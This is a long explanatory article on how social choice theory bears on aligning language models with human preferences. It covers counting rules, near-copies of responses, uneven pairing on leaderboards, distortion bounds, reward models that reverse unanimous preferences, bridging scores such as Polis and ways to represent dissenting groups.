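Researchers tested several methods on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Under RLHF, some of them did worse than if a coin toss had decided between responses. This also happened under random dictatorship and under a model designed to maximise total benefit, so changing the counting rule does not by itself prevent harm to individuals.

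The equivalence assumes that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities, that every question offers two responses, and that the training questions resemble the ones users later ask. A chatbot chooses among countless possible responses to questions its developer never foresaw, so the random dictatorship is best understood as what RLHF tends towards.

### Choosing a rule before counting

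Since training applies some rule anyway, Conitzer and colleagues propose choosing it openly. Several people rank the responses to a prompt, the developer combines their rankings by a stated rule, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. For the 100 voters, the collective ranking would be B, A, C under Borda and A, B, C under Copeland. Outsiders could see which rule the developer used and recount the ballots.

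Berker and colleagues suggest a test for choosing among acceptable rules. For each rule, the test splits the voters at random into two halves, counts each half separately, and measures how often the two results order a pair differently. This is repeated with many random splits, and the rule whose results differ least often is chosen. The idea comes partly from peer review. When the organisers of a large machine learning conference had two panels judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which many people took as a sign of arbitrary decisions.

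In the example, a rough calculation favours Borda over plurality. Two random halves of the 100 voters would disagree on an average of about 0.7 of the three pairs under Borda and about two of the three under plurality, because first choices are evenly divided. The 51–49 majorities behind A's victories would also flip in one half of the voters in most such splits.

Stability is useful when 100 or 1,000 people stand in for millions, but a stable rule can be unfair. A rule that always chose B, regardless of the ballots, would be perfectly stable. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only those that treat all voters alike and all options alike. They also count ties as partial disagreement, so that a rule can't do well on the test just by producing ties. Among the remaining rules, one that picks a stable compromise can still do better than one that follows a narrow majority,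 and some voters would object on principle to choosing the compromise.

The organiser should therefore publish the counting rule, or the test for choosing one, before anyone votes. With these ballots, a developer who sees the rankings first can make any of the three options win by picking a respectable rule.

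## Wrong results from honest voters

Publishing the counting rule in advance keeps a developer from picking the rule that suits it, but the result can still be wrong even if every voter is honest and the developer applies the rule as promised. The result can depend on how many versions of an option are on the list and how often each pair of options comes up. It can also fail to reflect how strongly people feel, or reverse a preference that every voter shares.

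### Several versions of the same option

A clone is an option that says nearly the same as another. Suppose the organiser adds a paraphrase of A to the ballot in the 100-voter example, and every voter ranks it just below A. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, but the Borda scores change:

| Option | Without the paraphrase | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 202 |
| Paraphrase of A | – | 102 |
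| B | 113 | 162 |
| C | 85 | 134 |

A gains 100 points because all 100 voters rank it above its paraphrase. B gains only 49, one from each voter who prefers it to A, so A now wins. If the organiser had paraphrased C instead, C would have won with 185 points to B's 177.

The effect is weaker when voters can't tell the versions apart. If half of them put the paraphrase above A, each version gets 152 points and B still wins with 162. A would need 12 such paraphrases to overtake B. That many are unlikely on a list of written rules, but quite possible among hundreds of generated responses.

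If only first choices count, a clone takes votes from the option it resembles. C wins the original plurality vote with 36 first choices. If those 36 people split equally between C and a paraphrase of it, each version gets 18 and A wins with 33. Elimination avoids this problem because it drops one version of C and transfers those ballots to the other.

Reward training ranks responses by Borda score when every pair counts equally, so it shares Borda's sensitivity to near-copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores of responses already in the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies are common because a language model that answers the same question many times tends to produce a few answers in many wordings. The number of wordings is weak evidence of which answer people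 prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a repair that gives crowded responses less weight:

1. The developer represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text.
2. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data.
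3. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the developer multiplies the term for each pair $y, z$ by $w(y)\,w(z)$.

Training then ranks responses by their weighted win rate,

$$\sum_z w(z)\,P(y \succ z),$$

where a response counts as tying with itself. In the paper's illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the third response then appears at (0.9, 1). It takes a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone.

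The weights alone would not fix the 100-voter example. Suppose A and its paraphrase split a third of the weight equally, and B and C get a third each. A still wins, with a weighted win rate of 59% to B's 54%. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually from one response to the next, so they should split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses, but in this example all 100 voters chose the same version. If the developer counts A and its paraphrase as tied, A's rate falls to 51% and B wins again.

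The repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding might place "give your own opinion" close to "never give your own opinion", since the two share most of their words, and the responses would then be weighted as duplicates even though they are opposites. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer no longer has to find every duplicate but must still specify when two responses count as close. Maximal lotteries have this difficulty too. Exact copies don't change them, but near-copies can, however close they are.

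On a short list, people can judge for themselves which options are similar. An organiser can look for pairs of options that voters nearly always rank next to each other, remove one option from a pair, and recount. If the winner changes, the organiser should merge the two options, publish the merged wording, and recount or hold a new vote.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest scores, but art came first after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. The scores from the weighted version barely changed. No humans took part, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in practice.

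Real leaderboards do provide evidence, though. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and it ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers submitted identical copies of a model and one copy ranked several places above the other. Chance can explain this, since each copy collects its own votes and the margins between models are small. At the time of the paper, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. A company could submit copies on purpose to get extra chances at a high rank, but a model can also rank too high by accident.

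Repeated questions can distort a ranking too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that many of the prompts users sent to Chatbot Arena were similar or identical. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added redundant prompts to an existing benchmark, chosen to bring down the top model. That model fell down the ranking under Elo, a chess rating system that works much like Bradley–Terry. A ranking based on a game-theoretic equilibrium, the idea behind Nash learning, did not change. Duplicates can therefore distort rankings of real models, but the evidence that they distort reward training is a proof and a simulation.

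### Pairs that come up too often

When people compare two options at a time, the organiser also decides how often each pair appears. In the example, B gets 49% of the votes against A and 64% against C. With equal numbers of each comparison, its win rate is 56.5%. If nine in ten of B's comparisons are against A, its win rate is

$$0.9 \times 49\% + 0.1 \times 64\% = 50.5\%.$$

A gets 51% against either opponent, so its win rate is 51% however the organiser pairs it. A has overtaken B only because B met its harder opponent more often.

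A Bradley–Terry model partly corrects for this because it accounts for the strength of each opponent. But the lead can still change with how often each pair is compared. When all pairs were equally common, B led A by 0.15 points. If the organiser instead collects 900 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, the best fit puts A ahead by about 0.01. If the organiser also collects 900 comparisons of A with C, B leads again by about 0.01, even though B's own comparisons have not changed.

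If the majorities form a cycle, comparing one pair more often than the others can decide the ranking, just as leaving a pair out can. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes a three-player cycle in which the Bradley–Terry model gives first place to the player who usually wins the most common pairing.

In simulations for *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025), items were mostly compared with others of similar strength. Borda-type scores did badly in all three scenarios because they mainly showed how well each item did against those similar items. A Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, did best when its assumptions were true. When they were false, its errors were about 2 to 62 times as large as those of a new method that doesn't rely on them.

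*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. This kind of uneven pairing is a sensible way to settle the top places with few votes, but it makes simple win rates misleading. These studies demonstrate the harm through simulations and proofs, but they don't show how much Arena's own ranking would change with even pairing.

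An organiser can detect the problem by counting how often each pair appeared. The simplest way to prevent it is to give every pair the same chance of appearing. If people have already voted, the organiser can calculate the result for each pair separately and then give all pairs equal weight, which returns B's score to 56.5%. But half of that score then depends on the 100 comparisons with C, which have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reweighting also can't supply a result for a pair that nobody compared.

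This problem is common in RLHF, where a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has enough comparisons. To do this, the developer again needs a measure of similarity.

### When the losing side cares more

Suppose 100 people choose between X and Y, and it is possible to measure how much each person values them on a scale from 0 to 1:

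| Voters | Value of X to each | Value of Y to each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all 100 | 30.6 | 74.5 |

X wins by 51 votes to 49, though Y's total value is 2.4 times as high. The 51 people who voted for X would hardly notice losing, while the 49 who voted for Y lose everything they wanted. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell this case from one in which the X voters care far more.

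Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as *distortion*. They compare the average value that people could have had with the average value they get from the model a method produces:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{average value of the best possible model}}{\text{average value of the model the method produces}}$$

The worst case covers every possible population. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best model, and a distortion of 4 means it might deliver only a quarter of the possible value.

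If people always chose whatever they valued more, however slightly, Borda's distortion would have no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues make the milder assumption that people sometimes choose the option they value less, and do so more often when the difference is small. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference between two scores replaced by $\beta$ times the difference between the values that person puts on the two responses. $\beta$ measures how reliably people follow their preferences. If $\beta$ is 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the second 1% of the time.

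These inconsistent choices carry information about how strongly people feel. With $\beta$ at 4.6, each of the 51 people who slightly prefer X would choose it only 61% of the time, while each of the other 49 would choose Y 99% of the time. Y would win with about 68% of the votes.

But votes don't fully reveal how strong preferences are, because choices become only slightly more reliable as an already strong preference gets stronger. Suppose 19 of 100 people value one option at 1 and all the rest at 0, while the other 81 value that option at 0 and each of the rest at 0.1. If $\beta$ is 4.6, every option wins about half its comparisons. With one vote per person, no counting rule can then pick out the option that the 19 prefer, although its average value is more than twice that of any other.

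This example is close to the worst that can happen under the best available method. Gölz and colleagues prove the following limits for very large numbers of comparisons:

| Method | Worst-case distortion | If $\beta$ is 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ when there are many options | At least about 2.34 |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | 2.34 |
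| Reward training with no penalty for drifting from the earlier model | At least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most about $\beta^2/4$ | At most 5.5 |
| Reward training with a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ | No general upper limit given |

If $\beta$ is 4.6, Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average value, and no method can guarantee more from one comparison per person. When the developer limits drift, the 43% is relative to the best model within the same limit. The guarantee holds whichever pairs people compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. With reward training, distortion has no upper limit under some ways of choosing pairs, even for a fixed $\beta$.

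The exponential result comes from a case with three responses:

- Nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response, $c$, that the earlier model almost never produces.
- The limit on drift stops the new model from producing $c$ much more often, so it has to choose between $a$ and $b$.
- Most people value $a$ a little and $b$ not at all, but a tiny group loves $b$.
- Because of that group, $b$ loses to $c$ slightly less often than $a$ does.
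- The reward model therefore scores $b$ higher, and the new model produces $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average value.

The case relies on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the earlier model produces. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how badly reward training can do when the two sets of responses match. All these limits describe worst cases and don't measure how much value users of any real chatbot have lost.

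These guarantees also concern the average across everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee does not extend to particular groups of users, and asks whether a model that adapts to its users could provide a guarantee for several groups at once.

Distortion also depends on the assumption that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. People who think everyone should have equal influence, however strongly they feel, would reject the standard and say that X won fairly. An organiser who wants strength of feeling to count has to ask about it, with ratings or a point budget, or at least by letting voters mark a preference as slight or strong. Collecting more comparisons per person is not enough on its own, because the lower limit on distortion still applies to Borda and Nash learning. A close result is a warning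 sign if most voters on the winning side marked their preference as slight and most on the losing side marked theirs as strong.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

The last fault arises when a reward model scores responses by their features but lacks the features it needs. Suppose the only feature is how strongly a response takes a side, with B at 0, A at 1 and C at 2. A *linear* reward model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With this one feature, it can rank the options B, A, C or C, A, B, but it cannot put A first, even if all 100 voters do.

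More features would solve that problem, but the reversal proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* can happen even when the features are sufficient to represent every voter's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce that problem to three responses. In the version below, everyone cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail, so a response's value is half its detail plus its accuracy:

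| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to everyone | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers R to Q, but the trained model ranks Q above R. The squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, so making one weight larger makes the other smaller. P differs from Q and R mainly in detail, and by a lot, so a high weight on detail makes the model much more confident about two of the three comparisons. Q and R are so similar that getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on detail.

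Developers don't normally impose this exact limit, but disagreement among voters can have a similar effect. Larger weights make the model more confident, and training penalizes a confident prediction heavily whenever some voters choose the other response. This keeps the weights small, so large differences that people disagree about may outweigh small ones that everyone agrees on.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width with limits on its parameters. Their polynomial construction needs only three voters, but the number of responses it needs grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks, including the transformers used in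 today's language models.

Hollender and Kraiczy think overriding a unanimous preference matters more when a developer trains a model on a constitution than in a public vote, where large numbers of people rarely all agree. They treat each principle in the constitution as a voter. If one principle favors helpfulness and another opposes toxicity, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still receive the higher score.

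The proposed remedy is to change the comparisons and keep the usual training method. Each comparison has a direction, which is how the two responses differ, and a length, which is how much they differ. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward model matches every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data. The proof assumes that each voter's preferences are linear and that at least two voters have different preferences.

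The developer can easily equalise lengths by rescaling each difference before training. In the example above, this puts R back above Q, but only narrowly, since two of the three comparisons still depend mostly on detail. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because the developer may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. The paper doesn't yet give the number a real dataset would need.

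Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the guarantee does not extend to majority preferences, which training can still reverse under these ideal conditions. They also question whether a developer should want to prevent this, since a compromise may be better than a model that switches completely whenever a narrow majority changes sides.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals happen with real human rankings. They used 2,710 votes from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each vote, five people had ranked four statements. They sampled 500 votes at a time, described each statement with an embedding of 768 numbers, and trained a linear Bradley–Terry model. The model reversed 2.24% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.71% of those that only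 a majority held.

They also offer a repair. Each response $a$ gets a small adjustment $\varepsilon_a$ on top of the score that its features $x_a$ earn under the weights $\theta$. The method then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon,\,u}\; \sum_a |\varepsilon_a| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b)} u_{ab}$$

subject, for every pair in which all voters or a majority prefer $a$ to $b$, to

$$\theta \cdot (x_a - x_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{ab} \ge \eta - \theta \cdot (x_a - x_b), \quad u_{ab} \ge 0.$$

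The first condition makes the adjusted scores follow the voters by at least a small margin $\eta$. The second measures how far the features alone fall short of that margin, and $\lambda$ sets how much that shortfall matters. The method also caps the size of each weight. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops enough majority preferences to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones. After training, the developer discards the adjustments, which exist only for responses in the data, and uses $\theta$ to score new responses.

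The repair cut reversals to 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences. But the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they trained the model on, so the figures don't show how well the repaired model would handle new statements. They also used a fixed embedding, whereas developers often train a much larger part of the reward model. The experiment shows that honest votes from real people can produce the fault in a simple reward model, but not how common the fault is in the reward models companies use.

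Before using a reward model, a developer can check for this by listing the pairs on which every voter agreed, including some held out of training, and counting how many the model ranks the wrong way round.

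## Representing groups that disagree

Even after an organiser merges the duplicates, balances the pairs and checks the reward model, the result may not show whether the same group loses every time or different people lose each time.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six language models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. In another, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking, yet every head-to-head result is the same 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the six alphabetically in both cases. In the first population, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least, while in the second they include every user's favourite.

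The example with 100 voters has a milder version of this problem. A single default would be the last choice of 18 people if it is B, 31 if it is A and 51 if it is C. If the developer could offer both A and C, 69 people would get their first choice and the other 31 their second.

An organiser who wants to represent the losing side better can look for an option every group supports, choose several options so that each sizeable group has one it supports, or state the disagreement in the final text.

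### Finding what opposing groups both support

A bridging score is high only when groups that usually disagree both support an option. The best-known one comes from Polis, the website where people agree or disagree with each other's statements, which Huang and colleagues also used for their public constitution. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software finds the groups and scores the statements:

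1. It records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. It fills in missing votes with the statement's average and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It places participants on a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, then multiplies these shares together.

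If group $g$ cast $N_g$ votes on a statement and $A_g$ of them were agreements, the score, called *group-aware consensus*, is

$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

As in the All Our Ideas formula, the extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate.

Suppose the software finds one group of 70 people and another of 30, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, of 70 | Agree, of 30 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
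|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 63 | 6 | 69% | 64/72 × 7/32 = 0.19 |
| T | 45 | 20 | 65% | 46/72 × 21/32 = 0.42 |

S has more support overall, but T scores more than twice as high because most of the smaller group agrees with it. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 80% of every group agrees, a statement scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so organisers should not compare scores between conversations.

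*Community by Design* (2025) calls the formula "largely ad hoc". One alternative is *max-min agreement*, the support a statement has in its least supportive group, which is 20% for S and 64% for T. Multiplication ranks a statement with 95% and 50% support above one with 60% in both groups, because high support in one group can make up for lower support in the other. Max-min agreement ranks the second statement higher.

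Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, does without separate groups. As *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains, its algorithm fits a model to all the ratings. In simplified form, it predicts person $p$'s rating of statement $s$ as

$$\hat v(s,p) = \mu + i_s + i_p + f_s f_p$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_p$ is how readily a person approves of statements in general. The numbers $f_s$ and $f_p$ place the statement and the person on a spectrum that the algorithm infers from the ratings, so their product measures support that comes from being on the same side. After these terms are accounted for, $i_s$ measures the statement's appeal across sides.

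Bridging has revealed useful agreement in a real dispute. In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained, and the participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The wording of statements mattered a good deal. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

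### Agreeing on goals and leaving the rules to experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) used bridging to set objectives for a chatbot that answers questions about mental health. They argue that a vote on responses or rules mixes up what people want with what they expect to happen. Two people may both want a user in crisis to survive but disagree about which answer makes that more likely. The researchers therefore asked the public about objectives and had experts work out the rules.

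They repeated the process for three kinds of question: general information, non-urgent problems and emergencies.

1. About 300 Americans discussed the subject on Remesh, a website for large group dialogues. They wrote more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. About ten people voted on each statement, and an algorithm predicted the missing votes.
2. The researchers estimated support for each statement by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, party, income and attitude to AI, among other divisions. GPT-4 turned statements with at least about 50% support in every segment into draft objectives, which seven mental health experts revised.
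3. About 300 people voted on the revised objectives. An objective passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment.

For each kind of question, between 96% and 98% of participants supported the final set of objectives as a whole. Support in the least supportive segment was 92% to 96%. An earlier process, which had asked the public about a policy for such questions, reached 76% support.

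The sample was unusually keen on AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national survey. That skew can't explain the result, because the researchers also checked support by level of excitement about AI. The objectives explain more, because few people would vote against aims such as the user understanding the issue better or avoiding impulsive actions.

Experts, not the public, chose the rules, which are harder to agree on than the objectives. They settled on 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. One rule is never to promise that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. A language model then graded responses against the rules, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of 65 responses. So the rules capture what experts think the objectives require.

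That division of labour suits mental health, where experts know more than the public about what helps. It would help less with the 100 voters, who might all agree that a user should come away better informed about a political dispute and still divide over A, B and C as before. This is partly because no expert can say how much a chatbot's neutrality is worth.

### Bland statements, small vetoes and missing groups

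Vagueness does not seem to help a statement win support across opposing groups. This counts against the common objection that bridging favours bland statements because the easiest way to avoid opposition is to commit to nothing. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compares the ambiguity of statements with their support in opposing Polis groups. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over the side that initially opposed them, and in a separate set of statements, high ambiguity also weakened supporters' enthusiasm, possibly because a vague proposal reassures neither side about what would happen in practice.

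But a clear statement can still be trivial. People on both sides of almost any divide would agree that "The AI should not insult users", but adopting it would change almost nothing about how the AI behaves. An organiser can test for this by taking a few dozen pairs of responses from the current model and counting how often one response fits the statement better than the other.

Bridging can also give a small group a veto. Suppose 95 people all support a statement and a separate group of five all oppose it. Its score is 96/97 × 1/7, or 0.14. If 52 of the 95 and three of the five support another statement, it scores 0.31, although it has 40 fewer supporters. With max-min agreement the veto is absolute, because unanimous opposition from a group of any size reduces the score to zero.

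*Community by Design* describes a compromise that weights groups by the square root of their size. Groups of 70 and 30 then have about 60% and 40% of the influence. Statement T still beats S, by 65% to 62%, but a group of five can't block what the other 95 people want, because it has only about 19% of the influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies blocking power directly. One of its rules gives small groups veto power in proportion to their size and moves towards an ordinary majority threshold as a group approaches half the voters. The analysis assumes that people vote honestly, which may be unrealistic when they have a veto.

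The right amount of blocking power depends on what happens when a proposal fails. A failed bill leaves the old law in place. A chatbot still has to answer users if every proposed rule fails, so it follows the developer's existing default. Broad veto power can therefore leave the developer with more power than any group of voters.

Bridging works better than a majority vote when a group is underrepresented, because it uses the share of each group that agrees. But it gives no weight to a group that is absent. If the 30 people in the smaller group had stayed away, S would have beaten T by 0.89 to 0.64.

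The groups also depend on which statements people vote on. If most of the statements are about regulation, Polis will mainly separate people by their views on regulation, and members of a religious minority may be split between both groups instead of appearing as their own. In the Uber conversation, the two dimensions of the map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes. Small and colleagues acknowledge that late statements and moderators' decisions affect Polis, as they do other wiki surveys. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) looks at how developers, organisers and participants shaped 119 Polis conversations.

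Konya and colleagues avoided some of this by using demographic segments, but people of the same age, party and religion can still disagree sharply. An organiser could calculate the score both ways and look closely at any statement that passes only one test. This requires enough real votes from even the small demographic segments. Konya and colleagues' first round had about ten votes per statement, so most of the estimated support came from predictions.

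### Giving each sizeable group a statement

Proportional selection can represent opposing groups even when they have no useful common ground. The organiser chooses several statements so that each sizeable group gets one it supports. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this with statements that a language model writes.

The guarantee, *balanced justified representation*, involves assigning each of $n$ people to one of $k$ statements, so that each statement represents $n/k$ people. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. An assignment fails if at least 20 people all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. The list of statements passes if at least one assignment leaves no such group.

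Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, a subject on which Americans are deeply divided:

1. They asked 100 Americans to write about their views and rate five example statements.
2. GPT-4o wrote candidate statements for clusters of like-minded people and predicted how each participant would rate them.
3. An algorithm picked the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating was best. It assigned the 20 people with the highest ratings to that statement, set them aside and repeated the process with everyone else until it had five statements.

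Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then showed the list to another 100 Americans and assigned 20 to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

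For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote five statements in one go, without the proportional algorithm. That list represented 78 people excellently or exceptionally, so much of the benefit seems to come from having five statements. The algorithm did better on the guarantee. When the researchers checked each list against the other, the largest group with a joint complaint was five people for the algorithm's list and nine for GPT-4o's. Both were well below the 20 needed for a violation, though an untested statement might have united more people.

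The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In practice, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantee to models that make errors, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

This form of proportionality also guards against bland compromises. Suppose two people must share a list of two statements. Each has a favourite worth 3 points to them and nothing to the other, and there are two compromises worth 2 points to both. A rule that adds up each person's points for the whole list prefers the two compromises, which give each person 4 points instead of 3. Fish and colleagues' guarantee requires the two favourites, because it measures how well a single statement represents each person.

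This method leaves out groups below the threshold. A group of 15 is too small to claim a statement on a list of five, but large enough to claim one on a list of ten. The organiser sets the threshold by choosing the length of the list, and should publish that threshold before the vote.

### Rankings and reward models for more than one group

Haghtalab and colleagues apply a similar idea to leaderboards. They call the top $k$ places *locally stable* if no more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded model to all $k$. In their 60–40 example, the top three are *a*, *b* and *c*, but 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them. That is more than a third, so the top three are not locally stable. Including *f* in the top three makes them stable.

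The method picks a few models that suit many users, sets those users aside and then looks for models that suit the rest. It is proven to limit the share of dissatisfied users to roughly $16/k$ for a list with $k$ places. This guarantee is loose, since the limit falls below 100% only when the list has more than 16 places, and the guarantee for a complete ranking is at least four times looser.

The method performed much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues used votes from Arena to create artificial users whose preferences clustered by type of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 models failed the test for the top five when users within a cluster had fairly similar tastes, and also failed for the top four when their tastes were very similar. The new rankings passed for top lists of every length. But the method has to choose which comparisons to show each user as it goes along,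 so a developer can't simply run it on old data.

For reward models, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several and giving each a weight $\alpha_j$. The weighted share of models that score $y$ above $y'$ should match the share of people who prefer it:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y) > r_j(y')] = P(y \succ y')$$

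The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the 100 voters, three reward models are enough:

| Reward model's ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 51% |
| B, C, A | 13% |
| C, B, A | 36% |

Together, the reward models rank A above B 51% of the time, A above C 51% and B above C 64%, exactly matching the voters' preferences. A single reward model can only rank one response in each pair above the other.

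The researchers acknowledge that matching every pair doesn't recover the real groups. In the example, the three models put A first with a weight of 51% and B first with 13%, but 33 voters have A as their first choice and 31 have B. Recovering the groups would take full rankings or linked votes from each person.

Halpern and colleagues train reward models one at a time, focusing each new one on the comparisons that the existing set gets most wrong. They tested this on four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. On new prompts, two to four models matched the split in opinion better than any single ranking could, and the improvement tapered off after about six.

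That comparison slightly favors the method because it counts only which response a single model ranks higher. A Bradley–Terry model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split would get no credit for the 60%. The advantage of using several models is that a developer can train separate chatbots, each with a consistent set of preferences. Nearly everyone might reject some of those preferences, but the researchers prove that a developer can remove such outliers and still match people's preferences fairly well.

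### Recording dissent in the constitution

A written constitution can also preserve disagreement. Beltoft and colleagues propose giving every provision one of three labels:

- *Settled*: deliberation has produced a text to which nobody has a material objection. Most provisions should have this label, including those based on human rights.
- *Contested*: people still disagree in good faith after deliberation. The constitution then contains a primary text and at least one minority text of equal standing, and records who proposed each and why.
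- *Underdetermined*: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until the model is in use. For example, if a model operates in countries with conflicting laws, the constitution can require it to obey whichever law applies without trying to reconcile them.

Any participant may propose labeling a provision as contested, but they must show that the disagreement would persist if people were better informed, that it is shared by a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. This requirement is meant to stop the deliberative body from using the label to avoid hard decisions. The same body drafts both the majority and minority texts, because a minority text written by someone else might lose because it was worse.

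Judges' dissenting opinions are a precedent for keeping the losing texts. Later courts sometimes adopt a dissent, and a minority text would likewise be available for the next revision. Keeping these texts also lets outsiders notice if one group's position is in the minority at every revision, and ask whether another group has captured the process.

The requirement that dissent belong to a constituency is hard to apply. The view of the 49 voters who prefer B to A could become a minority text if those voters were mostly religious or mostly old, but apparently not if they were spread evenly across society, even though just as many people would have lost. A bridging exercise could help by showing which people vote together, whatever their background, but Beltoft and colleagues tie contested status to social position.

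The line between facts and values is also unclear in the running example. Some people may oppose option A because they think a chatbot should stay out of politics, and others because they doubt it can read the evidence correctly. Better models might persuade the doubters but not those who object on principle. The deliberative body would need to ask for reasons as well as votes before choosing a label. The proposal's simulations test its resistance to bad actors, and nobody has yet shown that people can apply the labels consistently.

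### Which version a user gets

With several statements, reward models or versions of a provision, the developer still has to decide what each user sees. Halpern and colleagues and Beltoft and colleagues suggest several possibilities:

- **Show the range of views.** Everyone gets the same answer, which in the running example is close to option B.
- **Let users choose.** Someone who wants the evidence can ask for it, but the developer still needs a default.
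- **Pick a version at random, in proportion to its support.** This keeps variety in stories and images, but it has the drawbacks of any lottery when people expect equal treatment.
- **Refer the matter to a person.** Beltoft and colleagues think this is often right for high-stakes public services. Most users of a private chatbot have nobody to refer to.

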